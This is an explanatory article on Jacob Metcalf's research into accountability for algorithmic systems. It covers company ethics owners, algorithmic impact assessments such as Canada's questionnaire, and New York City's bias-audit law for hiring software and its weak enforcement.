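# Jacob Metcalf on algorithmic impact assessment and accountability for AI

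## Metcalf's career and his study of company ethics teams

Jacob Metcalf trained as a philosopher and studies accountability for AI, meaning who has to answer when software harms people, to whom, and what happens if the answer is inadequate. He did most of this work at Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York, and nearly all of it with co-authors. It includes interviews with ethics staff at technology companies and work on the design of impact assessments, the auditing of hiring software under a New York City law, and the role of affected people in testing AI systems.

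Metcalf holds a PhD from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and wrote his dissertation on environmental ethics and bioethics. In Kampfe's interview *On Data Ethics* (2018), Metcalf said he had moved into data ethics more or less by accident, when opportunities came up after graduate school and the subject looked as if it would matter. He also called regulation critical, because he thought companies could make plenty of money from other ways of handling data but would not switch unless they were forced or given a reason to.

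His early projects concerned research ethics. *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society*, which he wrote with Keller and boyd, brought together two years of discussion among a council of researchers from many fields. PERVADE (Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research), a larger project based at the University of Maryland, was a four-year collaboration among six institutions. The US National Science Foundation awarded it $3 million in August 2017. When Data & Society (2017) announced the grant, it explained that earlier work on data ethics had stalled for lack of empirical knowledge. Metcalf led the part of the project on informal ethics practices. According to PERVADE's *Computing Research Communities*, university ethics boards often do not review computing research, so the committees that select conference papers have become a checkpoint instead.

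Alongside his research, Metcalf has had a consulting firm, Ethical Resolve. Its clients have included Facebook, the consultancy Accenture and the engineers' association IEEE, according to Fast Company's profile *Jacob Metcalf*. This work gave him a closer view of the industry than most of its academic critics have, but also a commercial interest in companies' taking ethics advice. That interest is relevant to his assessments of people who give such advice for a living.

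In June 2026, Data & Society's page *Jacob Metcalf* listed him as an affiliate of the institute, a former senior researcher in its AI on the Ground program, and founder and chief operating officer of Eloso Intelligence. The program uses social science to study AI systems and their effects. The common description of Metcalf as its leader, which still appeared on the Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Jacob Metcalf* in January 2026, is out of date.

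### Actor and forum

An algorithmic system is software that makes or supports decisions about people, together with the organisation and people around it. For example, a hiring system includes the program that ranks job applicants, the employer that bought it and the recruiter who reads the ranking. An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a process that documents such a system, evaluates its likely effects and assigns responsibility for them. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) called AIAs an emerging form of accountability for organisations that build and deploy automated decision-support systems.

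"Accountability" is a vague term, though. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained in 2007 that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* deliberately defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

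For example, the treasurer of a tennis club (the actor) has to present the accounts to the members (the forum) once a year. The members can ask why the new roof cost twice the estimate, decide that the explanation is poor, and elect someone else. If the treasurer only pinned the accounts to a noticeboard, the club would have transparency. Bovens regards transparency as useful to accountability but not enough for it, since no particular forum need ever scrutinise what is on the board. Asking the members beforehand what sort of roof they would like is consultation rather than accountability, which in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct.

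Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only supplying information. His definition is broad in nearly every other respect. The forum can be a court or a parliament, but also a journalist or the actor's own superior. The obligation can be informal or self-imposed, and the consequence can be nothing more than bad publicity. An employee who answers to a manager is therefore accountable by this definition, which matters for company ethics teams.

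### Who the ethics owners are

In *Owning Ethics*, published in the journal *Social Research*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", their term for employees responsible for ethics across a technology company's products or divisions. The job was then new. The term comes from corporate speech, where to "own" a project is to be responsible for it across an organisation's divisions. Emanuel Moss was training as an anthropologist, and the paper is largely ethnographic.

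The three researchers interviewed 17 people from well-known companies, each with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California. Fifteen were team leaders or principals whose jobs included some responsibility for ethics. The other two were outspoken tech workers who supervised nobody. Most had a strong computer-science background; a few held MBAs or social-science degrees, and one came from the humanities. According to Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), an account of a seminar by Moss and Metcalf, their titles included responsible AI lead, civil liberties lead, and head of policy, product or legal teams. The researchers also drew on texts and on fieldwork, including meetings where ethics owners shared their experiences.

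Nearly all the interviewees traced their jobs to outside pressure. It came amid scandals over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum, racial bias in facial recognition and pre-trial risk scores, and software for the battlefield and immigration enforcement. Ethics owners had to turn that criticism into practices employees could follow in their everyday work. One ethics owner, at a company that sells software to other companies, had worked from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights towards a practical guideline for screening out problematic customers. She also gave conference talks, ran closed workshops for her peers, wrote academic papers and reviewed products.

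Ethics owners lacked the established practices and measures that colleagues who "own" legal affairs or security inherit, and they had no regulations to follow. They disagreed about where in the hierarchy they belonged, and whether they should report to an inward-facing executive such as the chief technical officer or an outward-facing one such as the chief executive. At nearly every meeting the researchers attended, someone said it was hard to get any measure of ethics into annual staff reviews, which were based on revenue, product launches and clicks. One interviewee remarked that ethics never earns a company money but can save it a great deal.

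### Three industry logics

*Owning Ethics* mainly argues that companies respond to criticism of the industry's usual ways of thinking by using those same ways of thinking. Metcalf and his co-authors describe three of these, which they call logics. They are assumptions that shape how technology firms organise themselves and later serve to justify the firms' power.

Meritocracy, in this setting, is the belief that success shows ability, and that ability in one field carries over to others. It makes engineers the natural judges of ethical questions. Some interviewees said engineers were best placed to judge whether a hypothetical harm was technically possible. Metcalf and colleagues point out that this also left engineers free to dismiss a worry as unrealistic. Codes of ethics and training courses rest on a similar idea, because they aim to help individual engineers make good decisions. When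 something goes wrong, people can then blame the individual who made the bad decision rather than the institution.

A senior management consultant gave the clearest example of technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical solutions. The consultant told the researchers that a company will have no issue with its AI if its data is good, it has checked the data for fairness and corrected any bias, and it has kept enough information to revisit decisions later. Problems arise, in the consultant's account, when the company skips those steps. On this view, an ethical failure is a defect that a good enough checklist will catch. But such a checklist would miss many of the most stubborn social effects of technology, which, as Moss pointed out at the Stanford seminar, come from products that work exactly as their makers intended.

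Market fundamentalism is the belief that an unrestricted market will find and reward the best solutions. For ethics owners, it mostly limits what they propose. A senior leader in one company's research division explained that an ethics process must seem to add value and must not become a "massive roadblock", because people are not required to follow it and otherwise won't. An executive worried that a firm playing by rules that "don't even exist" would put itself at a disadvantage. Ethics owners therefore tended to scale back their ambitions in advance.

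The researchers see two dangers in this. The first is that procedure makes ethical mishaps routine. They draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which NASA's engineers and managers followed reasonable risk procedures and gradually came to treat warning signs as normal. The parallel is only a warning, since the paper describes no company whose ethics procedure led to a comparable failure. The second danger is that companies copy one another based on limited information. They study public scandals, because those are visible, but learn little from the products that a competitor quietly decided not to launch. The whole industry can end up well prepared for the last scandal while overlooking the same everyday failings.

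### Tools and obstacles

A fuller report, Moss and Metcalf's *Ethics Owners* (2020), followed a year later. It again drew on interviews and observation in Silicon Valley, but covered the practical side of the job in more detail. Fancy's (2021) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The Ethics Owners*, lists tools that include public statements of principles, codes of conduct for employees, ethics review boards, and checks at stages of a product's development. In a radio interview, Wood's *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics*, Moss said an ethics owner might convene a "red team" to look for a system's weaknesses and ways to misuse it, or adapt the software that engineers already use to track their work so that it also records decisions with ethical implications.

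Moss and Metcalf describe the obstacles as six tensions that ethics owners have to navigate and do not resolve. Measurement may be the most damaging in companies that rely on metrics. Moss told Wood that there is "no metric for ethics", and most of the people the researchers had spoken to wanted one. A second tension concerns people about whom a company has no data. A ride-share company can see how a change to its app affects its riders, but it knows very little about neighbours who rely on the bus and never open the app, although more ride-share cars may affect them too. A third is scale, because technology companies are good at solutions that work everywhere, while harm depends on context. A practice that suits a company selling to consumers may not suit one selling to businesses, and sometimes it does not even transfer between teams.

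Ethics owners also found it easier to argue for a change that would limit harm than for one that would benefit users. Their own ethics did not always match the company's.

Moss and Metcalf recommend that ethics owners publish case studies, talk openly about failures, work with civil society groups and push for measures of impact that give weight to social benefit and justice. Some ethics owners were already sharing cases quietly at private gatherings. These proposals are sensible, but most depend on companies letting their staff discuss company mistakes in public, and the evidence in both studies suggests that few companies are willing to do so.

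### What the interviews can support

Interviews like these are good evidence of how insiders reason and which arguments they expect to persuade their bosses. Researchers would struggle to learn by other means that ethics owners drop proposals before anyone has rejected them. However, interviews with seventeen people at large Californian companies cannot show how common any of this is, and the researchers do not report how many interviewees invoked each logic. The logics were familiar from earlier scholarship on Silicon Valley, and they are so broad that it is hard to think of a practical step inside a company that would count against the theory. For example, an ethics owner's checklist counts as solutionism, while her trust in the engineers' judgement counts as meritocracy.

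The interviews also cannot show whether ethics owners make products less harmful. That would require comparing products made with and without their involvement, and speaking to the people on whom the products were used. The interviews could overstate ethics owners' influence, because staff have reason to exaggerate it, or understate it, because their best results may be products that were never released and that they are not free to discuss. Metcalf and colleagues said it was too early to know whether these efforts would produce more ethical organisations. The interviews took place before the summer of 2019, so they describe the role in its early years and not how such teams have fared since.

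The case for internal ethics work therefore rests more on argument than on measured results. Moss and Metcalf made that case in *Too Big a Word*, a Data & Society essay from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They observed that people use "ethics" to mean at least four things: moral justice, a company's values, legal risk, and compliance with procedure. Outside critics usually want justice, but companies are best equipped for compliance. Compliance is how a large organisation makes everyone take part and makes a particular person decide, even if it sounds like a poor substitute for justice. A demand for justice that never becomes a document, a test or a review is unlikely to change a product. Moss and Metcalf concluded that the larger goals were probably impossible without these dull internal procedures.

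They were also clear that ethics procedures can fail. A social media company may set up a rigorous review of its moderation decisions for the sake of transparency and still apply its rules unevenly. The procedures and the publicity around them can also serve as "ethics-washing", a show of concern that hides the need for larger changes. The human rights lawyer Philip Alston was harsher at a 2018 conference, where he half-joked that he wanted to strangle ethics because the word was undefined and unaccountable in a way that human rights are not. Incentives add to the problem. Harvard Business Review's *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies* (2019) describes companies where a moral victory can look like a punishment while a questionable product earns its makers a large bonus.

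The defence and the criticism are compatible, because internal procedure may well be necessary and still be far from sufficient. By Bovens's definition, it lacks a forum separate from the company. Ethics owners do have a forum of a sort in the executive who can demand reasons, overrule a review and decide who gets promoted, but that executive belongs to the company whose conduct is in question and answers for its revenue. A job applicant whom a ranking program wrongly screens out cannot question the company's review board and probably does not know that it exists. At the Stanford seminar, Moss and Metcalf suggested that governments could require due diligence, for instance by making companies that automate decisions set out how they prevent bias. Such a rule would oblige the company to give an account, but someone outside it would still need the power to question that account and to act if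 it was inadequate.

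## How an impact assessment can hold an organisation to account

In 2021 Metcalf and four co-authors published two works on how impact assessments might give outsiders that power: the conference paper *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* and a longer Data & Society report, *Assembling Accountability*, with Emanuel Moss as lead author. In both, they draw on older kinds of impact assessment, such as those for building projects and personal data, and warn that an organisation can complete an assessment and still miss the damage it does.

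### Harm and impact

A harm is an adverse consequence as people experience it, and an impact is a measure that institutions agree to act on as a stand-in for that harm. In Data & Society's example, the impact is the difference in a hiring program's error rates between men and women, and the harm is unfair exclusion from a job.

Suppose 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men apply, and the program wrongly rejects 20 of the women and 10 of the men. The impact is a gap of ten percentage points, and 30 people are harmed. The employer could close the gap by adjusting the program until it wrongly rejects 20 men as well. The impact would then be zero, but 40 people would be harmed. Metcalf and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law here, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

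Institutions use impacts anyway because harms depend on each person's circumstances and are hard to compare. A shared measure also lets different experts work on the same problem. A chemist can trace a toxin through groundwater, a clinician knows what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist knows how children exposed to it learn. Together they can connect the toxin level in a water sample to a child's trouble at school.

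Measures of error also miss the harm done by systems that work exactly as intended, which Moss had pointed to at the Stanford seminar. Data & Society called this the specification dilemma. A false match by a facial recognition program can lead to a wrongful arrest, and better accuracy would prevent some of those arrests. But police could use a perfectly accurate program to identify everyone at a demonstration, and people who expected that might stay at home.

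### Why impacts depend on who must answer for them

The two works argue that impacts and accountability are "co-constructed", meaning that people build them together. An effect becomes an impact only once some party has to answer for it, and that party can answer only for effects that it and its forum have agreed how to measure.

In 2016, for example, the city council of Menlo Park, California, was considering a large development near the town centre, and the city's planners hired a firm to estimate the city's finances with and without it. Residents cared about children's education and street safety, but the firm counted these as costs to the city budget, for which the council answered to voters. A school board with the power to block the project would probably have asked about class sizes.

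Metcalf and colleagues argue that impacts are constructed, but they say explicitly that constructed impacts can still be real. Designers of an AIA therefore make a mistake if they choose a metric before deciding who will receive the results, because the choice of metric already determines much of what the organisation will have to answer for.

### The ten components

Researchers at Data & Society compared five established kinds of assessment, covering city finances, the environment, human rights, data protection and privacy. They read laws, histories and sample reports, and found ten components common to all five. The comparison shows how assessments work, but not how much harm they prevent.

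An environmental case from the report has all ten. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. The source of legitimacy was the National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress had passed decades earlier. Anadarko was the actor, and the forum was the Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency that could question the plans, ask for changes and refuse a permit.

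Authority of this kind can weaken through legal endogeneity, the process by which regulated companies come to define what compliance with a law means. Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh, who developed the idea, note that laws are often ambiguous and managers want discretion. Companies therefore write their own compliance procedures. If the regulator accepts those procedures as good enough, it lets the company do the regulator's job. An AIA could in this way become a formality that shows only that an AIA was carried out.

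Timing has two components. The catalysing event is what triggers the assessment, in this case a proposal to build on federal land. The time frame is when the assessment takes place, in this case before the agency decided on the permit, while Anadarko could still change its plans. Critics say privacy assessments often get the time frame wrong, because an agency can do them at any time before launch, even after it has settled the design.

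The agency gave the public access to the environmental report and opened a consultation period in which anyone could comment. Consultation easily becomes a formality. The rules on privacy and data protection assessments require it but do not specify what it should achieve beyond notifying people.

Anadarko hired assessors from Big Horn Environmental Consultants to provide the evidence. They sent fieldworkers to record the condition of the air, soil and water, along with any vulnerable species and archaeological remains. They then estimated the impacts of the wells, graded them by severity, and compared them with the impacts of a smaller project and of no project. Assessors who depend on industry for work have a reason to be lenient. Letting Anadarko choose its assessor was tolerable mainly because a separate agency would examine the result.

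The last component is harms and redress. Big Horn recommended ways to reduce the damage, and a developer may have to set money aside to restore the land. If an assessment is inadequate, people the project harms may have grounds to sue. US courts found the environmental review of the Dakota Access oil pipeline inadequate. Redress fails when affected people have no way to report a harm that the assessors left out. Data & Society cites research on environmental assessments that overlooked the communities living closest to proposed sites for dangerous facilities, often communities of colour.

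### Myanmar and Allegheny County

In 2018 Facebook hired a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar. More than half a million Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh, and critics accused Facebook of helping to spread the hatred behind the violence. BSR's staff visited the country and interviewed about 60 people. Their report covered effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression, but according to Data & Society it never used the word "refugee" or a synonym. Metcalf and colleagues found two mentions of genocide, one about Facebook's removal of military officials from the platform and the other about remedies Facebook could offer victims.

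Counting words is a rough test of a report, and the stronger criticism is that Facebook controlled the process. No law required the assessment, and Facebook commissioned it and decided how to respond, so the company was both actor and forum. Facebook did publish the report, which is unusual, and the company removed accounts linked to the army, including the commander-in-chief's. Metcalf and colleagues credit the removals to public pressure and the assessment together. But BSR's report already mentioned removals of military officials, so the finished document cannot have prompted all of them.

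In the second case, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, asked in 2015 for a program to help staff decide which hotline reports of child abuse to investigate. The tool calculates a risk score from public records, such as those on mental health, criminal justice and earlier contact with child-welfare staff. The records sometimes cover several generations of a family.

The score predicts two outcomes that stand in for abuse. Metcalf and colleagues describe these as whether someone will report a child again if staff dismiss the first report, and whether the child will enter foster care if staff investigate it. The first depends on who chooses to make a report, and the second on what officials and courts decide. Neither captures the suffering of a child whom nobody reports. Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* (2018) both works draw on, argued that this definition of maltreatment was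 the largest source of racial bias in the system. If officials have treated some families unfairly in the past, the tool will predict the same treatment in future.

Nobody has carried out an AIA of the tool, but several experts have audited it. A statistical audit examined whether its predictions were equally accurate across racial groups. Two ethicists judged it on the assumption that families would experience an investigation mainly as support. Eubanks talked to struggling families who avoided voluntary help, because each contact with the county created a record that might raise their score. Data & Society remarked that these accounts could seem to describe different systems, and concluded that only a forum with recognised authority could combine such evidence. A forum would be needed to reach a decision, but part of the disagreement is factual, and the county could learn more from a survey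 than from a consensus about how many families turn down help.

### The assessor's regress

Suppose the county now wants to be sure it has found every harm the tool might do, so it carries out an AIA. To know whether the AIA was adequate, the county has to check that the AIA detected the possible harms. But it needs an AIA to know what those harms are. Metcalf and colleagues called this circle the assessor's regress. They modelled it on one the sociologist Harry Collins had described in scientific disputes, where researchers trust a result because it came from a good instrument and trust the instrument because it gives good results.

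Metcalf and his co-authors propose deciding by consensus whether an assessment is complete, because no party can judge this on its own. Regulators lack field research and close contact with affected communities. A company that judges its own work can set its own standard, and outside investigators cannot see how the system was designed. These parties and the affected people could agree that an assessment has covered enough, in a forum with the authority to act on it.

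This solves the procedural problem, because a forum can rule that an assessment is complete enough to act on, much as a jury ends a trial with a verdict. The ruling can still be wrong. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of environmental risk assessments, which helped to set permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later found to harm children's thinking and behaviour. The regress can also return in another form, since someone has to decide who belongs in the forum before its members can agree on anything.

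The circle is also less tight in practice than in theory, because people discover harms without any AIA. In the Gender Shades audits, Joy Buolamwini and colleagues tested commercial facial recognition from the outside and found it least accurate for women with dark skin. A follow-up found significantly less bias in the products they had audited than in those they had not. Public embarrassment apparently did part of what a forum does, at least for a fault that the companies could measure and fix.

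Consensus takes a lot of resources to reach, and it may never come. A company that profits from a system has an incentive to prolong the discussion. Data & Society's own account of the history of environmental assessment suggests that consensus may be less necessary than the two works claim. Lawsuits did much to establish what an adequate assessment must contain, and a court's ruling binds the losing side whether or not it agrees.

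### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government already has a compulsory AIA. The Treasury Board, which oversees government spending, requires agencies to complete an online questionnaire about their automated decision systems. The answers produce a score and one of four impact levels, and the level determines the safeguards the agency must adopt.

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the AIA for a system that sorts overseas applications for temporary resident visas by complexity. The system can automatically find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse one, and they make the final decision on each application. The immigration department described the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", and its answers gave the system an impact level of 2, or moderate. Only nine of the 65 questions about risk asked for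 a long written answer.

Some of the ten components are sound. The Treasury Board's directive supplies legitimacy, and the assessment is meant to come before launch. The government published the AIA and a National Research Council review that praised the model's transparency. Other components are weak. The department answered the questions about its own system, and many of the supporting documents are not public. Data & Society identified elections, public comment and the courts as the forum for such assessments, but visa applicants, as foreign nationals, cannot vote in Canada. The trigger is also open to interpretation. Canada's defence department decided that a hiring application did not need an AIA because the program did not make the "final" decision on a candidate. This interpretation resembles legal endogeneity inside a government.

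To compare the official account with applicants' experience, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit communities about Canadian immigration. About 5% were in groups of posts specifically about temporary visas. Applicants compared bank balances to work out how much money was enough. One described a friend who reported C$1,500 for a four-hour layover and received a refusal citing insufficient assets. Others wondered whether their nationality or a US visa would affect their chances. Many posts were about waiting, sometimes with a wedding or a birth approaching. The AIA treated the system's effects as reversible, but it left out how months of uncertainty affect a family's plans.

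People who post on such forums are not typical applicants, and their posts cannot show that the sorting system made anyone wait longer. The system probably shortens the wait for simple cases. The study is therefore better evidence of a gap in the questionnaire than of harm by the system. It was possible only because Canada publishes its assessments.

### Cost and cooperation

Data & Society deliberately recommended no particular arrangement of the ten components, arguing that assessment regimes develop over time and that affected communities should help shape them. This will frustrate anyone who has to draft a law. The advice to keep impacts close to harms is also hard to apply when nobody can measure how close they are. Still, the two works set a minimum requirement of a forum outside the organisation with the power to demand changes. The Myanmar assessment clearly fails to meet it, and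 Canada's AIA comes close to failing.

Critics of environmental assessment, the model both works rely on most, blame it for delay and paperwork. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court agreed with much of that complaint and told judges to defer more to agencies. The environmental statement in that case, for an 88-mile railway in Utah, ran to more than 3,600 pages. The problem could be worse for software, because it changes more often. Reviewers of Canada's visa system endorsed retraining its models every three months, and a full assessment each time would be excessive. Data & Society accepts that a program that alphabetises a list needs no AIA, while one that decides who gets a job may well need one, but it does not set a threshold.

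In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst described a problem that a stronger forum would not solve. An assessment relies on expertise and information that only a system's creators have, so firms will always have some discretion over it, and the regulation cannot work without their willing cooperation. Selbst suggested that regulators study how firms develop software and find the "pause points" at which they can hand over information. Duties that fit a firm's routines are easier to comply with, but they also give the firm more influence over what compliance means. The Bureau of Land Management depended less on goodwill because Anadarko could not drill without a permit, but most software does not need one.

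Even a weak duty may do some good. In earlier work that Data & Society discusses, Selbst argued that an obligation to assess a system gives an organisation a reason to find out what the system does and whom it affects. Government agencies often do not know these things about the software they buy.

### The law in late 2026

Legislators have recently postponed or dropped such duties. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the effects of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

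In the United States, Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required annual impact assessments, according to *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The state repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, attributes the change to growing concern about over-regulation. The replacement law does not require impact assessments and takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

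The new law gives rights to individuals instead. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a company turning someone down must describe the decision in plain language, including the program's part in it. The person can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, but cannot correct a score or a prediction. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They require companies to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with an exception for some hiring tools.

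These rights can help a rejected applicant more directly than an assessment she may never read. But she cannot learn from an explanation of her own case whether the program rejects people like her more often than others. She also cannot enforce Colorado's law herself, because only the state's attorney general can do so, according to ArentFox Schiff.

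## What New York's hiring-audit law and the courts can enforce

New York City already requires some employers to publish the comparison that a rejected applicant in Colorado will not see. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Metcalf co-wrote two studies of the law, both published in 2024. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched employers' websites for audit results. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who carry out the audits or help companies prepare for them.

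### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". An employer that uses a covered tool to screen job applicants, or employees up for promotion, must get a new audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. It has to notify only city residents, according to Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023). Candidates can ask for a human review instead, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law's duties apply to employers and employment agencies but not to the vendors that build most of the tools, largely because few vendors are within the city's jurisdiction.

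The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) explains the calculation. The auditor calculates the share of each race and sex category that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected category. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

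Local Law 144 sets no failing score. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and the law does not adopt it. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can therefore publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and Cooley notes that DCWP passes discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

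### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An article in the National Law Review concluded that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the main or only factor in the decision.

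Suppose two employers buy the same ranking program. One gives the ranking 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between the CV and the interview, so it needs an audit, while the other weights all three equally and does not need one. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer that decides its tool is exempt.

The phrase "substantially assist" was controversial before the law took effect. Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments that DCWP received in the last round of consultation. Civil society groups wanted to remove the phrase because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Some of the researchers had also submitted comments, so they came to the study with a position on the law.

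### 391 employers and 18 reports

In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as a determined job seeker might. After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

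A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report somewhere the students did not find. It may also have commissioned an audit and withheld the result, which would break the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

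The study is good evidence about what job seekers can find. Students who failed to find a report clicked through 19 pages on average, and one employer introduced its report with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The study cannot measure how many employers break the law or what share comply, because nobody knows how many use covered tools. Its sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added to their sampling list employers that they already knew had posted reports, which probably raised the share of employers they found with reports. The students never submitted applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers emailed.

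*Auditing Work* is less careful on this point. It describes "extremely low compliance" based on 19 public audits, although it also acknowledges that a missing audit does not prove a violation.

### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the aim of the law but did not think it worked well. One said its definition of a covered tool "creates huge loopholes". Auditors often had to start by discussing with a client whether an audit was worth paying for.

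Auditors also had trouble getting data. The employer must commission the audit, but the vendor usually holds the records and may refuse to share them, citing trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The same auditor said the city's guidance on sampling was so limited that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. Some clients had no records of applicants' race or sex and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client without gender data assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women, because the US population is split that way.

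The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for audits, some carried out the audits, some advised on how to fix the problems found, and some certified that others had done the audits properly. Several did more than one of these jobs. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should not give advice. Others argued that working closely with clients produced better data and therefore better audits. US law bars a public company's financial auditor from selling it certain other services, but Local Law 144 contains no such rule. Some employers had asked another department in the company to do the audit and called it independent.

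These interviews are better evidence of how audits can go wrong than of how often they do. Some auditors with published reports declined to take part, and those who did had a commercial interest in how future laws define their work. Still, they had little to gain by admitting how easily an auditor could manipulate a result.

### What the published audits leave out

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. The gap is smaller than it looks because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The reports in *Null Compliance* contained about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough to put an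 audit in the 53%.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest ratios that were possible given the missing data. Suppose that 50 more people had applied in the example above without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, women's selection rate would fall to 60 out of 250, or 24%, and the ratio to 0.6. If the tool selected all 50, the rate would be 44% and the ratio 1.1. Where the audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants were distributed like the others, the figure fell to 28%.

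An audit may also reveal little about the employer that posted it. The rules let employers pool their data, so a company can publish results based on few or none of its own applicants. Auditors can use test data when real data is scarce, and at least one auditor tested a tool on scores from a random number generator.

Employers may also be withholding bad results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues learned of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but could not establish why. Employers have a reason not to publish, because a low ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue them. The maximum fine for a single violation is $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost much more.

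### How the city enforces the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement during the law's first two years. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

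Those 17 are not confirmed violations. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison does not cover employers that published nothing. It does suggest that the city missed problems in documents it had. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list possible faults in the hiring audits' quality, data and methods, and in the auditors' independence. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and had produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection.

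DCWP relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law, and it receives few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence means little because the agency had hardly looked for any. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

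Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned its discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt 2026). An Illinois employer can therefore violate the AI provisions through its tool's discriminatory effects, while a New York employer violates Local Law 144 only by failing to audit, publish or notify.

### The case for the law and for employers' discretion

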